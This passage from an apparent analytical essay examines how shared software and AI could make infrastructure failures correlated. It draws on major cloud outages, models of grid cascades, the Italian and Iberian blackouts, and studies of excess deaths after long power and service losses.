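In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit on a wider range of tasks, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, a gain 44 per cent as large as independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, that figure fell below 30 per cent.

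These results make it unsafe to assume that AI systems from different suppliers will fail independently. Human programmers' errors also overlapped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so the results do not show that AI is worse than people in this respect. But AI could spread shared errors more widely, because a few models could end up writing the software for a hundred regions whose human engineers have different training, equipment and habits.

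### CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare

Large outages of shared software are examples of common-mode failure outside the laboratory. The widest in recent years began on 19 July 2024, when the American security firm CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty data file to computers running its protective software. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to hospitals, airlines and banks, which tend to buy such protection. Hospitals paused non-urgent surgery, and airports had delays that lasted for days (Axios, 2025).

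CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to every customer at once, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then many of the affected machines were crashing every time they restarted, so they could not download a correction. Staff had to repair them one by one, often in person, and it took about ten days to restore 99 per cent of them.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 had a different kind of cause. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, runs a database called DynamoDB that many of its other services need. Computers find the database by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses, each in a separate location, so that updates would continue if one location failed.

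According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy of the program that updates the database's addresses was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which removed every address for the database in northern Virginia. After that, none of the copies could install a new list, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand. Running the copies in three locations protected well against a fire or a power cut, but not against a flaw in how the copies worked together.

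AWS restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages its physical servers had built up such a backlog that it could not recover by itself. AWS had no established procedure for that situation, so engineers tried several measures before slowing the incoming work and restarting parts of the system. The help desk switched to another region as planned, but a different fault then stopped customers from opening or updating support cases.

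Axios reported that the outage disrupted Medicare platforms, Zoom, Venmo, WhatsApp and many other services. Reuters called it the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike outage, as University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) noted. Even so, most of the damage stayed within one of AWS's many regions, in Virginia. Servers already running there kept working, and customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still use them. But the regions were not completely separate. For about an hour and a half, some users of AWS's data-analysis service could not run queries anywhere in the world, because the service checked their identities in Virginia.

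The next big outage involved a machine-learning system. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic for a large share of websites, uses a machine-learning model to tell people from automated visitors. On 18 November 2025, a file that supplies data to that model doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed across Cloudflare's network. The cause was an ordinary mistake in the software around the model, not an error in the model's output. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and service was fully restored after about six.

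Large outages continued in 2026. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) names Microsoft, AWS, Google, Verizon and Cloudflare, so some of the same suppliers appear again. All three earlier failures ended within hours or days, and none left whole countries without electricity or water. They are good evidence that a single fault can reach thousands of organisations at once, but weak evidence about what would happen if those organisations lost their most important services for weeks.

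Comparing the repairs suggests that D, the death toll per region without outside help, depends on whether repairs require someone on site. AWS and Cloudflare could fix their own systems centrally, and most customers recovered without doing much. CrowdStrike's customers needed someone to visit each machine. If a shared AI controller damaged equipment, or left it in a state that only a technician on site could correct, every region would need technicians at once.

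### The dispute over Amazon's failures in March 2026

On 5 March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). The outage was one of four serious incidents in a week.

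The Financial Times then reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

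Amazon disputes much of this. It replied publicly that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Amazon also said that AWS was not involved and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

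The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. "AI-assisted changes" can include code a person wrote after asking an AI tool for advice, so the deleted phrase doesn't prove that AI wrote any faulty code. It does suggest that someone inside Amazon saw a wider pattern than the single incident the company admits to. Public evidence shows that bad advice from AI contributed to at least one failure, but not that AI-written code caused any of them.

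Bad advice can be a common cause of failure. An outdated wiki page misleads the people who read it, but an AI tool that relies on the page can repeat the mistake to every engineer who asks a related question. If engineers at a hundred utilities used the same tool, the same wrong answer could reach all of them within days, and each would think they had decided independently.

### Attacks on a shared component

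The calculation with the hundred regions assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker causes them deliberately. To disable a hundred separately controlled regions, an attacker would have to succeed a hundred times, and the later regions would have warning from the earlier ones. With a shared controller, one success might be enough. The attacker can also choose the worst moment, such as a cold spell or an existing emergency, when help is already scarce.

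A shared component will also attract more capable attackers as more services depend on it, because it becomes a more valuable target. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine and disrupted shipping terminals, factories and hospitals far beyond that country. Attacks can also be physical. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that military action in early 2026 affected the infrastructure of large cloud providers in the Middle East.

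Separate controllers are also vulnerable to attack, since many small operators probably have weaker defences than a large supplier. If attackers could use AI to break into a hundred separate systems at once, separate control would give much less protection than it does now.

### The competence of large suppliers

Defenders of concentration can fairly argue that the alternative to one excellent supplier is often many mediocre ones. A small water company may have one or two people maintaining its computers, while a large cloud company has thousands of engineers, constant monitoring and the money to rehearse for disasters. Most of the cloud company's customers probably have fewer failures than if they ran their own machines.

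The break-even condition accounts for this, since competence lowers q. A skilled supplier can also lower D by repairing faults quickly. AWS's engineers traced their outage to the database's DNS records in less than an hour, and a small company might have taken much longer. So the objection holds wherever the gain in safety is greater than the extra deadliness of failing together. It probably holds most of the time for billing or office software, where hardly anyone dies even if every customer loses service at once.

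The objection is strongest if the small suppliers were never independent. A hundred water companies that each bought cheap software written with the same AI model would have both a high failure rate and a shared flaw. One careful supplier would be better in every respect. Splitting up a supplier makes sense only if the pieces end up with different software, people and ways of working.

Even skilled engineers miss some faults, though. CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare are among the most capable firms in their fields, and their engineers had already removed the faults they knew how to look for. The faults that remain in a well-tested system tend to be unusual, and they may reach every customer before anyone has seen them. AI models may have a similar problem, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Better models will make fewer errors, but a larger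 share of those errors may be ones that every model makes.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest a compromise: combining many different algorithms into one shared system. In their simulations of hiring, this did about as well as separate algorithms on one measure and better on another, although they are unsure whether it is practical. Combining algorithms could make a controller's decisions more accurate. It would not help if the software that combined them crashed, and the coding studies suggest that models which look different may add less variety than expected. A simpler precaution is to release each update to a few regions first and wait before releasing it to the rest. That would probably have confined the CrowdStrike failure to a small number of machines, but it does not protect against a flaw that has been present everywhere for years and causes failures only under unusual conditions.

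A shared controller's safety is also very hard to verify. In a decade, a hundred separate controllers provide a thousand controller-years of experience, enough for about ten failures at a rate of 1 per cent, so engineers can estimate that rate fairly well. One shared controller provides only ten controller-years in the same period. Its owners would need about 3,000 years without a failure to be 95 per cent confident, from its record alone, that its yearly chance of failure was below 0.1 per cent. They could test its parts and study near misses instead, but those methods work best for kinds of failure that somebody has already imagined. A government choosing between the two designs would therefore have much weaker evidence for q than for p.

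## How a failure spreads from one service to the next

Services that share no component can still cause one another to fail, because each needs what the others supply. These failures usually start with electricity, since almost everything else runs on it.

### A blackout hour by hour

Suppose the power fails across a large region at noon. Trains, traffic lights and most petrol pumps stop immediately. Mobile phone masts switch to batteries, towns draw water from raised tanks, and hospitals and data centres start diesel generators. Real backup times vary widely, but in this example the masts' batteries last 4 hours, the water tanks 12 hours and the generators' fuel 48 hours.

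At four o'clock the mobile network goes down. Shops with generators can no longer take cards if their terminals use that network to reach the banks, and repair crews lose contact with their control rooms. At midnight the water tanks run dry wherever the pumps have no generator. By the second day the generators need more fuel. The depot has no electricity to load its tankers, and nobody can phone the drivers or pay the supplier, so the hospital's generator stops at noon on the third day.

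A three-hour blackout would have spread much less, because every backup would have outlasted it. The outcome depends on whether power is restored before the backups run out. Repairs also slow down the longer the blackout lasts, because the crews restoring power need phones and fuel too.

### The branching ratio

The branching ratio condenses such a chain into one number. Call it λ. One initial failure causes λ further failures on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the total is:

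1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

A ratio of 0.5 therefore gives an average of 2 failures in all, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. The same increase in the ratio adds far more failures when the ratio is close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.59 adds less than half a failure to the average, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

*A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) applies this mathematics to blackouts. At a ratio of exactly 1, every cascade eventually dies out, but some grow so large first that only the size of the system limits the average cascade size. Among large cascades, one ten times as big is about 32 times as rare, because the probability is inversely proportional to the size raised to the power 1.5. Above 1, some cascades still die out by luck, and the rest grow until they reach the limits of the system. At 1.2,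 about 31 per cent of cascades reach those limits if each failure has many small, independent chances of causing others.

At a ratio of 1, large cascades can also do more total harm than small ones, despite being rarer, if harm grows faster than the number of failures raised to the power 1.5. Deaths might grow that fast, because a larger failed region gets less outside help per person.

On real grids, each failure seems to lead to well under one more on average most of the time. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) covers 14 years of power-line failures at a large North American utility. Each failure led to 0.28 more on average, and 84 per cent of cascades did not spread beyond the lines that failed at the start.

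Failures spread more on some days than on others, so the average ratio of 0.28 understates the risk of a large cascade. If the ratio were always 0.28, a single failure would grow to ten or more about once in 3,000 cascades. In the utility's records, about one cascade in 140 got that far, though some of those began with several failures at once. The ratio was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in cascades with it. Part of the 0.55 may come from storms knocking out several lines independently, rather than from one failure causing another.

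When two or more lines failed at the start, the cascade continued 25 per cent of the time if the lines were in separate parts of the network and 16 per cent of the time if they were connected. A fault in control software used at many sites would probably cause scattered failures, so it could be more likely to lead to a continuing cascade than a local accident such as a fallen tree.

Studying one kind of failure at a time can also make the ratio look too low. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) showed this for different kinds of outage within a grid, and the same applies across services. Suppose each power failure causes, on average, 0.5 further power failures and 0.4 communications failures, and each communications failure causes 0.5 further communications failures and 0.4 power failures. An engineer who counted only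 power failures caused by other power failures would expect 2 failures in all, including the first. With both kinds counted, the ratio is 0.9 and the average total is 10. Nobody appears to have measured this ratio for essential services as a whole.

### Buldyrev's model of two networks

A branching ratio leaves out which part depends on which. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, put those dependencies at the centre of a model, which *Nature* published in 2010. It has two networks of the same size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station supplies one computer, and that computer controls the station, so if either fails the other does too. Within each network, links run at random. A cascade goes as follows:

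1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The losses may break each network into separate clusters. Only stations and computers in their network's main cluster keep working.
3. Everything outside the main cluster fails, and so do its partners in the other network.
4. Those losses can break up the networks further, so steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing more fails.

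Two networks that depend on each other in this way are much more fragile than one. A single random network can hold together if its members average just over one link each, but an interdependent pair needs an average of about 2.45 links per member.

Suppose each member of a network has four links on average. In a single network, the main cluster shrinks gradually as members fail and disappears when 75 per cent have failed. An interdependent pair collapses when about 39 per cent have failed, and the working share of each network drops suddenly from about 31 per cent to almost nothing. A single network that lost the same share of its members would still have about 54 per cent working.

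The collapse is abrupt because each round of losses in one network acts like a new random attack on the other, which then damages the first in return. If the initial damage is below the threshold, the rounds get smaller and stop. If it is slightly above the threshold, many rounds of modest losses can pass before everything fails, so the system might seem to be settling down. Highly connected hubs make a single network tougher but protect linked networks less, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

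Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual again if enough members of each network can work without a partner. For example, a phone mast with backup power can work without the grid until that power runs out.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a related conclusion without mathematics in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot immediately understand. He called it tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few substitutes. He argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident in which several small faults combine. Extra safety devices may not prevent it, because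 they add parts that can interact.

Perrow also thought that nobody could organise such a system well, because people on the spot need the freedom to improvise when its parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures.

Critics of Perrow's theory replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet rarely suffer disasters, thanks to constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. The theory is also hard to test, since people often discover how complex a system is only after it has failed. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly predictable. AI could make them less predictable if operators cannot tell why it acted.

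### Italy in 2003

At 03:01 on 28 September 2003, current jumped from a high-voltage line in Switzerland to a tree, and the line switched off. Other lines took over its load. The operators did not know that one of these lines could safely carry the extra load for only about 15 minutes, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association that coordinated the grids of continental Europe.

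Ten minutes after the fault, the Swiss control centre phoned Rome and asked for a 300-megawatt cut in Italy's imports, which were running at up to 6,700 megawatts. The cut took another ten minutes and was too small. The right response would have been to switch off the pumps that were using about 3,500 megawatts in Italy to move water uphill for storage. At 03:25 the overloaded line also failed when current jumped to a tree, probably because heat had made the line sag.

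The rest happened too fast for people to intervene. Within about 12 seconds, the remaining lines into Italy switched off, leaving the country's grid isolated and short of power. Automatic equipment disconnected pumps and some customers, which briefly held the frequency at about 49 hertz (the normal level is 50). But power stations kept dropping out, and *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) notes that the automatic disconnections could not bring demand down to match supply. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after separating from the rest of Europe.

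About 56 million people lost power. It returned to most of the north before 08:00, the rest of the mainland by 17:00 and Sicily at 21:40. Cutting the lines to Italy had kept the collapse from crossing the border, and automatic controls elsewhere in Europe absorbed the sudden surplus of power.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began when the grid's voltage rose too high. Shortly after noon, Spanish and French operators calmed two episodes of oscillations in the grid, but their measures raised the voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes what followed.

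At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada switched off, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of wind and solar power. The equipment behind it had also been helping to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further. Other generators then disconnected to avoid damage, which raised it again. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, according to ENTSO-E's earlier report, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Automatic equipment in Spain and Portugal then disconnected customers, but this defence works against a shortage of power and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The whole Iberian system went down at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first disconnection.

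Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but about 42 per cent of that equipment's capacity was not connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch it on by hand, which took too long. Many renewable generators also did not respond to changes in voltage. Still, the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanation that Spain had too much renewable energy.

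Nearly 60 million people live in the affected area. Phone networks, transport and emergency services had severe difficulties, which roughly match the start of the hour-by-hour sequence above. Protective equipment cut the ordinary lines to France at 12:33:21, and the rest of Europe was unaffected apart from a small area near the border. According to ENTSO-E (2025), operators restored the main grid at 00:22 in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain, with help from the lines to France and Morocco.

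In both countries' collapses, each failure must briefly have caused more than one other. A ratio measured over 14 mostly ordinary years is therefore a poor estimate of how many further failures each one causes at the worst point of a collapse.

### What the network models leave out

The Italian and Iberian collapses both happened almost entirely within the electricity system. The *Nature* version of Buldyrev's paper used the Italian blackout as its example of power stations and internet servers shutting one another down, but UCTE's investigation gives little support to that account. None of the four main reasons it lists for the blackout is a breakdown of communications equipment.

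When a power line fails, its current shifts to other paths, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away rather than next to it. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures based only on a grid's layout with simulations of the power flowing through it. The two agreed only loosely in tests on 40 areas of the eastern US grid, and the paper concluded that relying on layout alone can mislead.

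Connections between networks can make them safer. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues simulated a grid based on Poland's in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014). A connected communications network let a control centre detect and relieve overloads. In two versions of the simulation, more connections made the grid tougher, even when power cuts could knock out some of the communications. In a third version, generators and customers dropped off the grid as soon as their communications failed, and more connections made it weaker. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic because engineers design grids to prevent such disconnections. However, with no communications network, the grid was more fragile in a simulation with realistic physics than a simple contagion model suggested.

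A moderate number of connections between networks may be best. In the simulations in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a few links let one network absorb another's excess load, but too many made the largest cascades more frequent.

Grids can also stop a cascade by splitting into islands, each with its own supply. On 4 November 2006 a German operator switched off a line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. Overloads followed, and the European grid split into three. More than 15 million customers lost power for about two hours, but none of the three parts collapsed. Splitting doesn't always work. In 2003 Italy's grid collapsed two and a half minutes after it was separated from the rest of Europe. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) suggests that islands and the deliberate disconnection of customers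 help explain why many large blackouts stop before they reach a whole grid.

No single power grid covers the world, so a worldwide cascade would have to travel partly through something other than power lines, such as shared software, payments or fuel supply. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a United Nations briefing, drew on a survey with 254 respondents. Of 302 hazards, infrastructure disruption was among the ten that respondents most agreed could escalate into a global catastrophe. The briefing adds that AI could make many hazards worse, particularly if advanced systems controlled critical infrastructure. These are informed opinions, and the survey did not test any route by which a blackout could become global.

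### Loops between AI and the grid

The third version of the Polish simulation shows how AI could make cascades worse. When the AI that helps to run a grid fails, operators lose some help if the equipment holds a safe setting. But if the equipment shuts down whenever its instructions stop, the software failure causes a power failure, which could cut power to more data centres and stop more of the software that the grid needs. When engineers design the equipment, years before any emergency, they largely decide how it will respond.

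Losing software that only gives advice can also be dangerous if nobody notices the loss. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. Power lines went out of service without their knowledge, and the resulting blackout affected about 55 million people in the United States and Canada.

AI's demand for electricity is growing quickly. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey projection that data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. AI could account for around 70 per cent of the total.

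Data centres can also disturb the grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. On 10 July 2024, a faulty high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief dips in voltage within about 80 seconds. Around 60 data centres switched to their own backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. Much of the data centres' protective equipment counted the dips, disconnected them from the grid after several in quick succession, and kept them off it until someone reconnected them by hand.

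Each data centre had protected itself sensibly, but their combined loss of demand pushed up the voltage, and the grid's operators had to bring it down. No wider blackout followed, but the later blackout in Spain showed how dangerous high voltage can be. If far bigger data centres used similar settings, the sudden loss of demand could be many times larger. Many sites would then drop out at once for the same reason (a common-mode failure) and start a cascade.

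### Automated agents that react to one another

The best-documented case of automated systems driving one another out of control comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. US regulators found that the program set its selling rate by trading volume, without regard to price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

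In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The exchange's software automatically halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover when trading resumed. People still disagree about how much of the crash the selling program caused, and US authorities later charged a trader in London whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure.

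These programs were dangerous because they were fast and reacted to one another, even though none was advanced by today's standards. Software for car chargers, home batteries and power trading could form a similar loop. A low price might make a million cars start charging, the extra demand would raise the price, and the cars would all stop together. The cars would be more likely to start and stop together if the same AI model controlled their charging.

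A grid cannot pause for five seconds while people work out what is happening, because supply has to match demand continuously. Operators would need limits set in advance, such as random delays before devices respond or a cap on how much demand can change at once. No known blackout has started with AI agents reacting to one another, so this part of the argument is an extrapolation from finance.

### Using AI to contain cascades

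AI might have helped in Italy. The two line failures were 24 minutes apart, enough time for software to work out how long the second line could last and recommend switching off the pumps. In Spain, nobody would have had time to read advice once the disconnections began. Faster automatic voltage control might have prevented the collapse, but it does not require AI. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that solutions were already technically feasible.

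AI could probably do more before a cascade starts. The North American utility that Dobson, Carrington and colleagues studied had 614 lines, so about 188,000 different pairs of lines could fail together, and 38 million groups of three. Simulating every group in detail would take a very long time. A model trained on a sample of simulations could quickly pick out the most dangerous groups for engineers to examine and suggest where to split the grid if one of them failed.

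Such a model would be least reliable for new kinds of failure. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the Iberian collapse was the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose. An AI system trained only on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of this kind of failure.

If AI made cascades less likely, companies might also respond by sending more power through the same lines, which could return the risk to its earlier level. UCTE reported that growing international trade in electricity had led operators to run the European grid closer and closer to its limits. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues describe some evidence that grids tend to drift towards the load at which the branching ratio reaches 1, as society balances reliability against cost. Dobson, Carreras and Newman proposed keeping the ratio below a fixed ceiling.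 This would prevent the risk from returning to its earlier level, but companies would have to leave some of the grid's capacity unused.

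## How losing essential services kills people

A blackout that ends within a day, as Italy's did in 2003, kills few people relative to the number who lose power. The causes of death change as an outage gets longer. Medical equipment and emergency calls fail within hours. Heat, cold and carbon monoxide kill over days, unsafe water and missed treatment over weeks, and hunger over months.

### Medical equipment and emergency calls

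The first people at risk are those who need electricity for treatment at home, such as patients on ventilators or oxygen machines. In New York City, 7.6 per cent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Not all of these people are in immediate danger, since the figure includes those who use nebulisers for asthma, and some machines have batteries. But when the batteries run out, the patient may need an ambulance while many other people need one too.

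Calling an ambulance requires a working phone network. On 18 September 2025 the Australian operator Optus upgraded a firewall, and for almost 14 hours many calls to Triple Zero, the country's emergency number, failed. RNZ (2025) reported that an independent review found Optus had given its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia had chosen a method that shut down equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls still connected by another route, which probably made the fault harder to notice. About three quarters of the more than 600 emergency calls made through that part of the network failed, according to Information Age.

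Optus was slow to grasp how serious the outage was. It notified the government of a problem at 2.45 pm, and seven minutes later reported that the problem was over and might have affected up to ten calls. The government learned the full extent the next afternoon, according to the *Opening Statement* of DITRDCSA, the department responsible for communications. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but police later told Optus that only two were linked. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call obligations (ACMA, 2026).

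More than 450 failed calls led to only two deaths, presumably because many callers were not in mortal danger or could try another phone. If every network in the country had failed, trying another phone would not have helped.

Hospitals can usually generate their own electricity, but they also depend on software. The best evidence on what happens when hospitals lose software comes from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a computer system until its owner pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a list of attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It compared each attacked hospital with others that were attacked at least five weeks later.

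Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). If 3 in 100 of these patients would normally have died, about 4 in 100 died during an attack. The data don't cover younger patients, and Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital is still very unlikely.

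When a cyberattack forces a hospital to turn patients away, they go to other hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that during a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases. If software shared by most hospitals failed, there might be no unaffected hospital nearby to take the ambulances, so deaths could rise by more than Neprash and colleagues measured.

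### Heat, cold and carbon monoxide

The blackout of 14 August 2003 reached New York City at about ten past four on a hot afternoon, and the last neighbourhoods got their power back the following evening. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell modelled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather, season and day of the week, and compared deaths on the two days of the blackout with the number the model predicted.

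Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent (95 per cent range 28 to 287) and other deaths by 25 per cent (12 to 41), about 90 extra deaths in total. The risk of death stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so these were not just people who would have died a few days later anyway. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* gives the overall increase as 28 per cent and lists possible reasons: people had to climb stairs when the lifts stopped, ambulances took longer to arrive and pharmacies closed.

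In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid and left millions of people without reliable power for several days. The state's final count was 246 deaths, most of them (161) from exposure to cold, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Another 25 people died because an existing illness got worse, for instance after they missed dialysis or lost their oxygen supply. Dangerous roads led to 22 deaths, carbon monoxide to 19 and fires to 10. Carbon monoxide is a common danger in blackouts because people run generators or burn fuel indoors.

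BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated a much higher toll by comparing all deaths in Texas, excluding those from COVID-19, with the number expected. It found 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range of 426 to 978. According to KUT (2021), neighbouring states that had the storm but no widespread outages did not have a similar spike. This is fairly good evidence that the loss of power, and not just the weather, killed people in Texas, although temperatures and housing differ between states.

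The Iberian blackout of April 2025 lasted about ten hours and came in mild weather. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, half of them from carbon monoxide or fires. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a model trained on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. In Spain, 167 more people died over three days than predicted, with a range of 28 to 300. More than half of these excess deaths were among women aged 85 or over. Portugal had no clear increase in deaths.

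*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Its baseline was about 3,480 deaths over the three days, so Konstantinoudis and Riou's 167 extra deaths would be a rise of nearly 5 per cent. They put the rise at only 2.4 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their own count.

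### Unsafe water and interrupted treatment

The best evidence on a long outage in a modern society comes from Puerto Rico, which Hurricane Maria hit on 20 September 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households. By the end of the year, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. About 14 per cent of households were unable to get medicines, and nearly 10 per cent had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

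Kishore and colleagues estimated that Puerto Rico had 4,645 excess deaths between Hurricane Maria and 31 December 2017. The range was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the surveyed households had reported only 38 deaths after the storm. Relatives attributed about a third of those 38 deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) used the island's death register instead and counted deaths up to the end of February 2018. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a much narrower range of 2,658 to 3,290. In the poorest municipalities, deaths were 43 per cent above the expected number, and the risk stayed high throughout the period.

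Many of the deaths came from illnesses that people can normally live with for years. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared the six months after the storm with the same months a year earlier. Death rates rose by 18 per cent for heart disease, 17 per cent for kidney failure and 15 per cent for diabetes. The death rate from sepsis rose by 43 per cent. Dirty water and poor hygiene can lead to sepsis, but so can late treatment, and death certificates don't show which was responsible. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the loss of services did not cause all of the excess deaths.

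Unsafe water can kill faster when it contains sewage. After water treatment and sewerage broke down in Zimbabwe's cities, cholera infected nearly 100,000 people in 2008 and 2009 and killed more than 4,000, according to the World Health Organization. Cholera is easy to treat with clean water, salts and sugar, so most of those who died would have survived if health care had not failed too.

### Why official counts and excess-death estimates differ

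Officials usually decide case by case which deaths to count. Texas counted a death only if a medical certifier verified its link to the storm, according to FOX 4's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*. In Puerto Rico, the Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every case, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner out on damaged roads. If a man's heart fails after he climbs ten flights of stairs in a blackout, his death will probably be recorded as heart disease.

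An estimate of excess deaths includes that man, because it does not depend on anyone linking his death to the blackout. The gap between the two methods can be enormous:

| Event | Official count | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 64 at first | 2,975 (Santos-Burgoa and colleagues) or 4,645 (Kishore and colleagues) |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 in one week (BuzzFeed News) |
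| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 over three days (Konstantinoudis and Riou) |

Estimates of excess deaths can also be wrong, because they depend on how many people were present. Suppose an island of a million people would normally have 1,000 deaths in a month and records 1,050, an excess of 50. If 100,000 people had left after a storm, the expected number would be only about 900, so the excess would be 150. When Santos-Burgoa and colleagues ignored migration out of Puerto Rico, they found 1,191 excess deaths, less than half their preferred figure. Even the higher figure omits people who left and then died on the US mainland, as the University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* points out.

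The estimated number of excess deaths also depends on the period measured. Over the full week after the Iberian blackout, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Spain. Some very frail people may have died a few days early, so that fewer died later in the week. Chance may also explain part of the early rise. García-García and colleagues compared the three days with 161 similar spring periods over six years and found a larger excess in 11 of them.

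The blackout also interrupted Spain's death-reporting system for a few days. A much longer and wider outage could stop officials from counting the dead at all, and researchers would have to estimate the death toll afterwards from surveys like the one in Puerto Rico.

### A worldwide outage lasting one week

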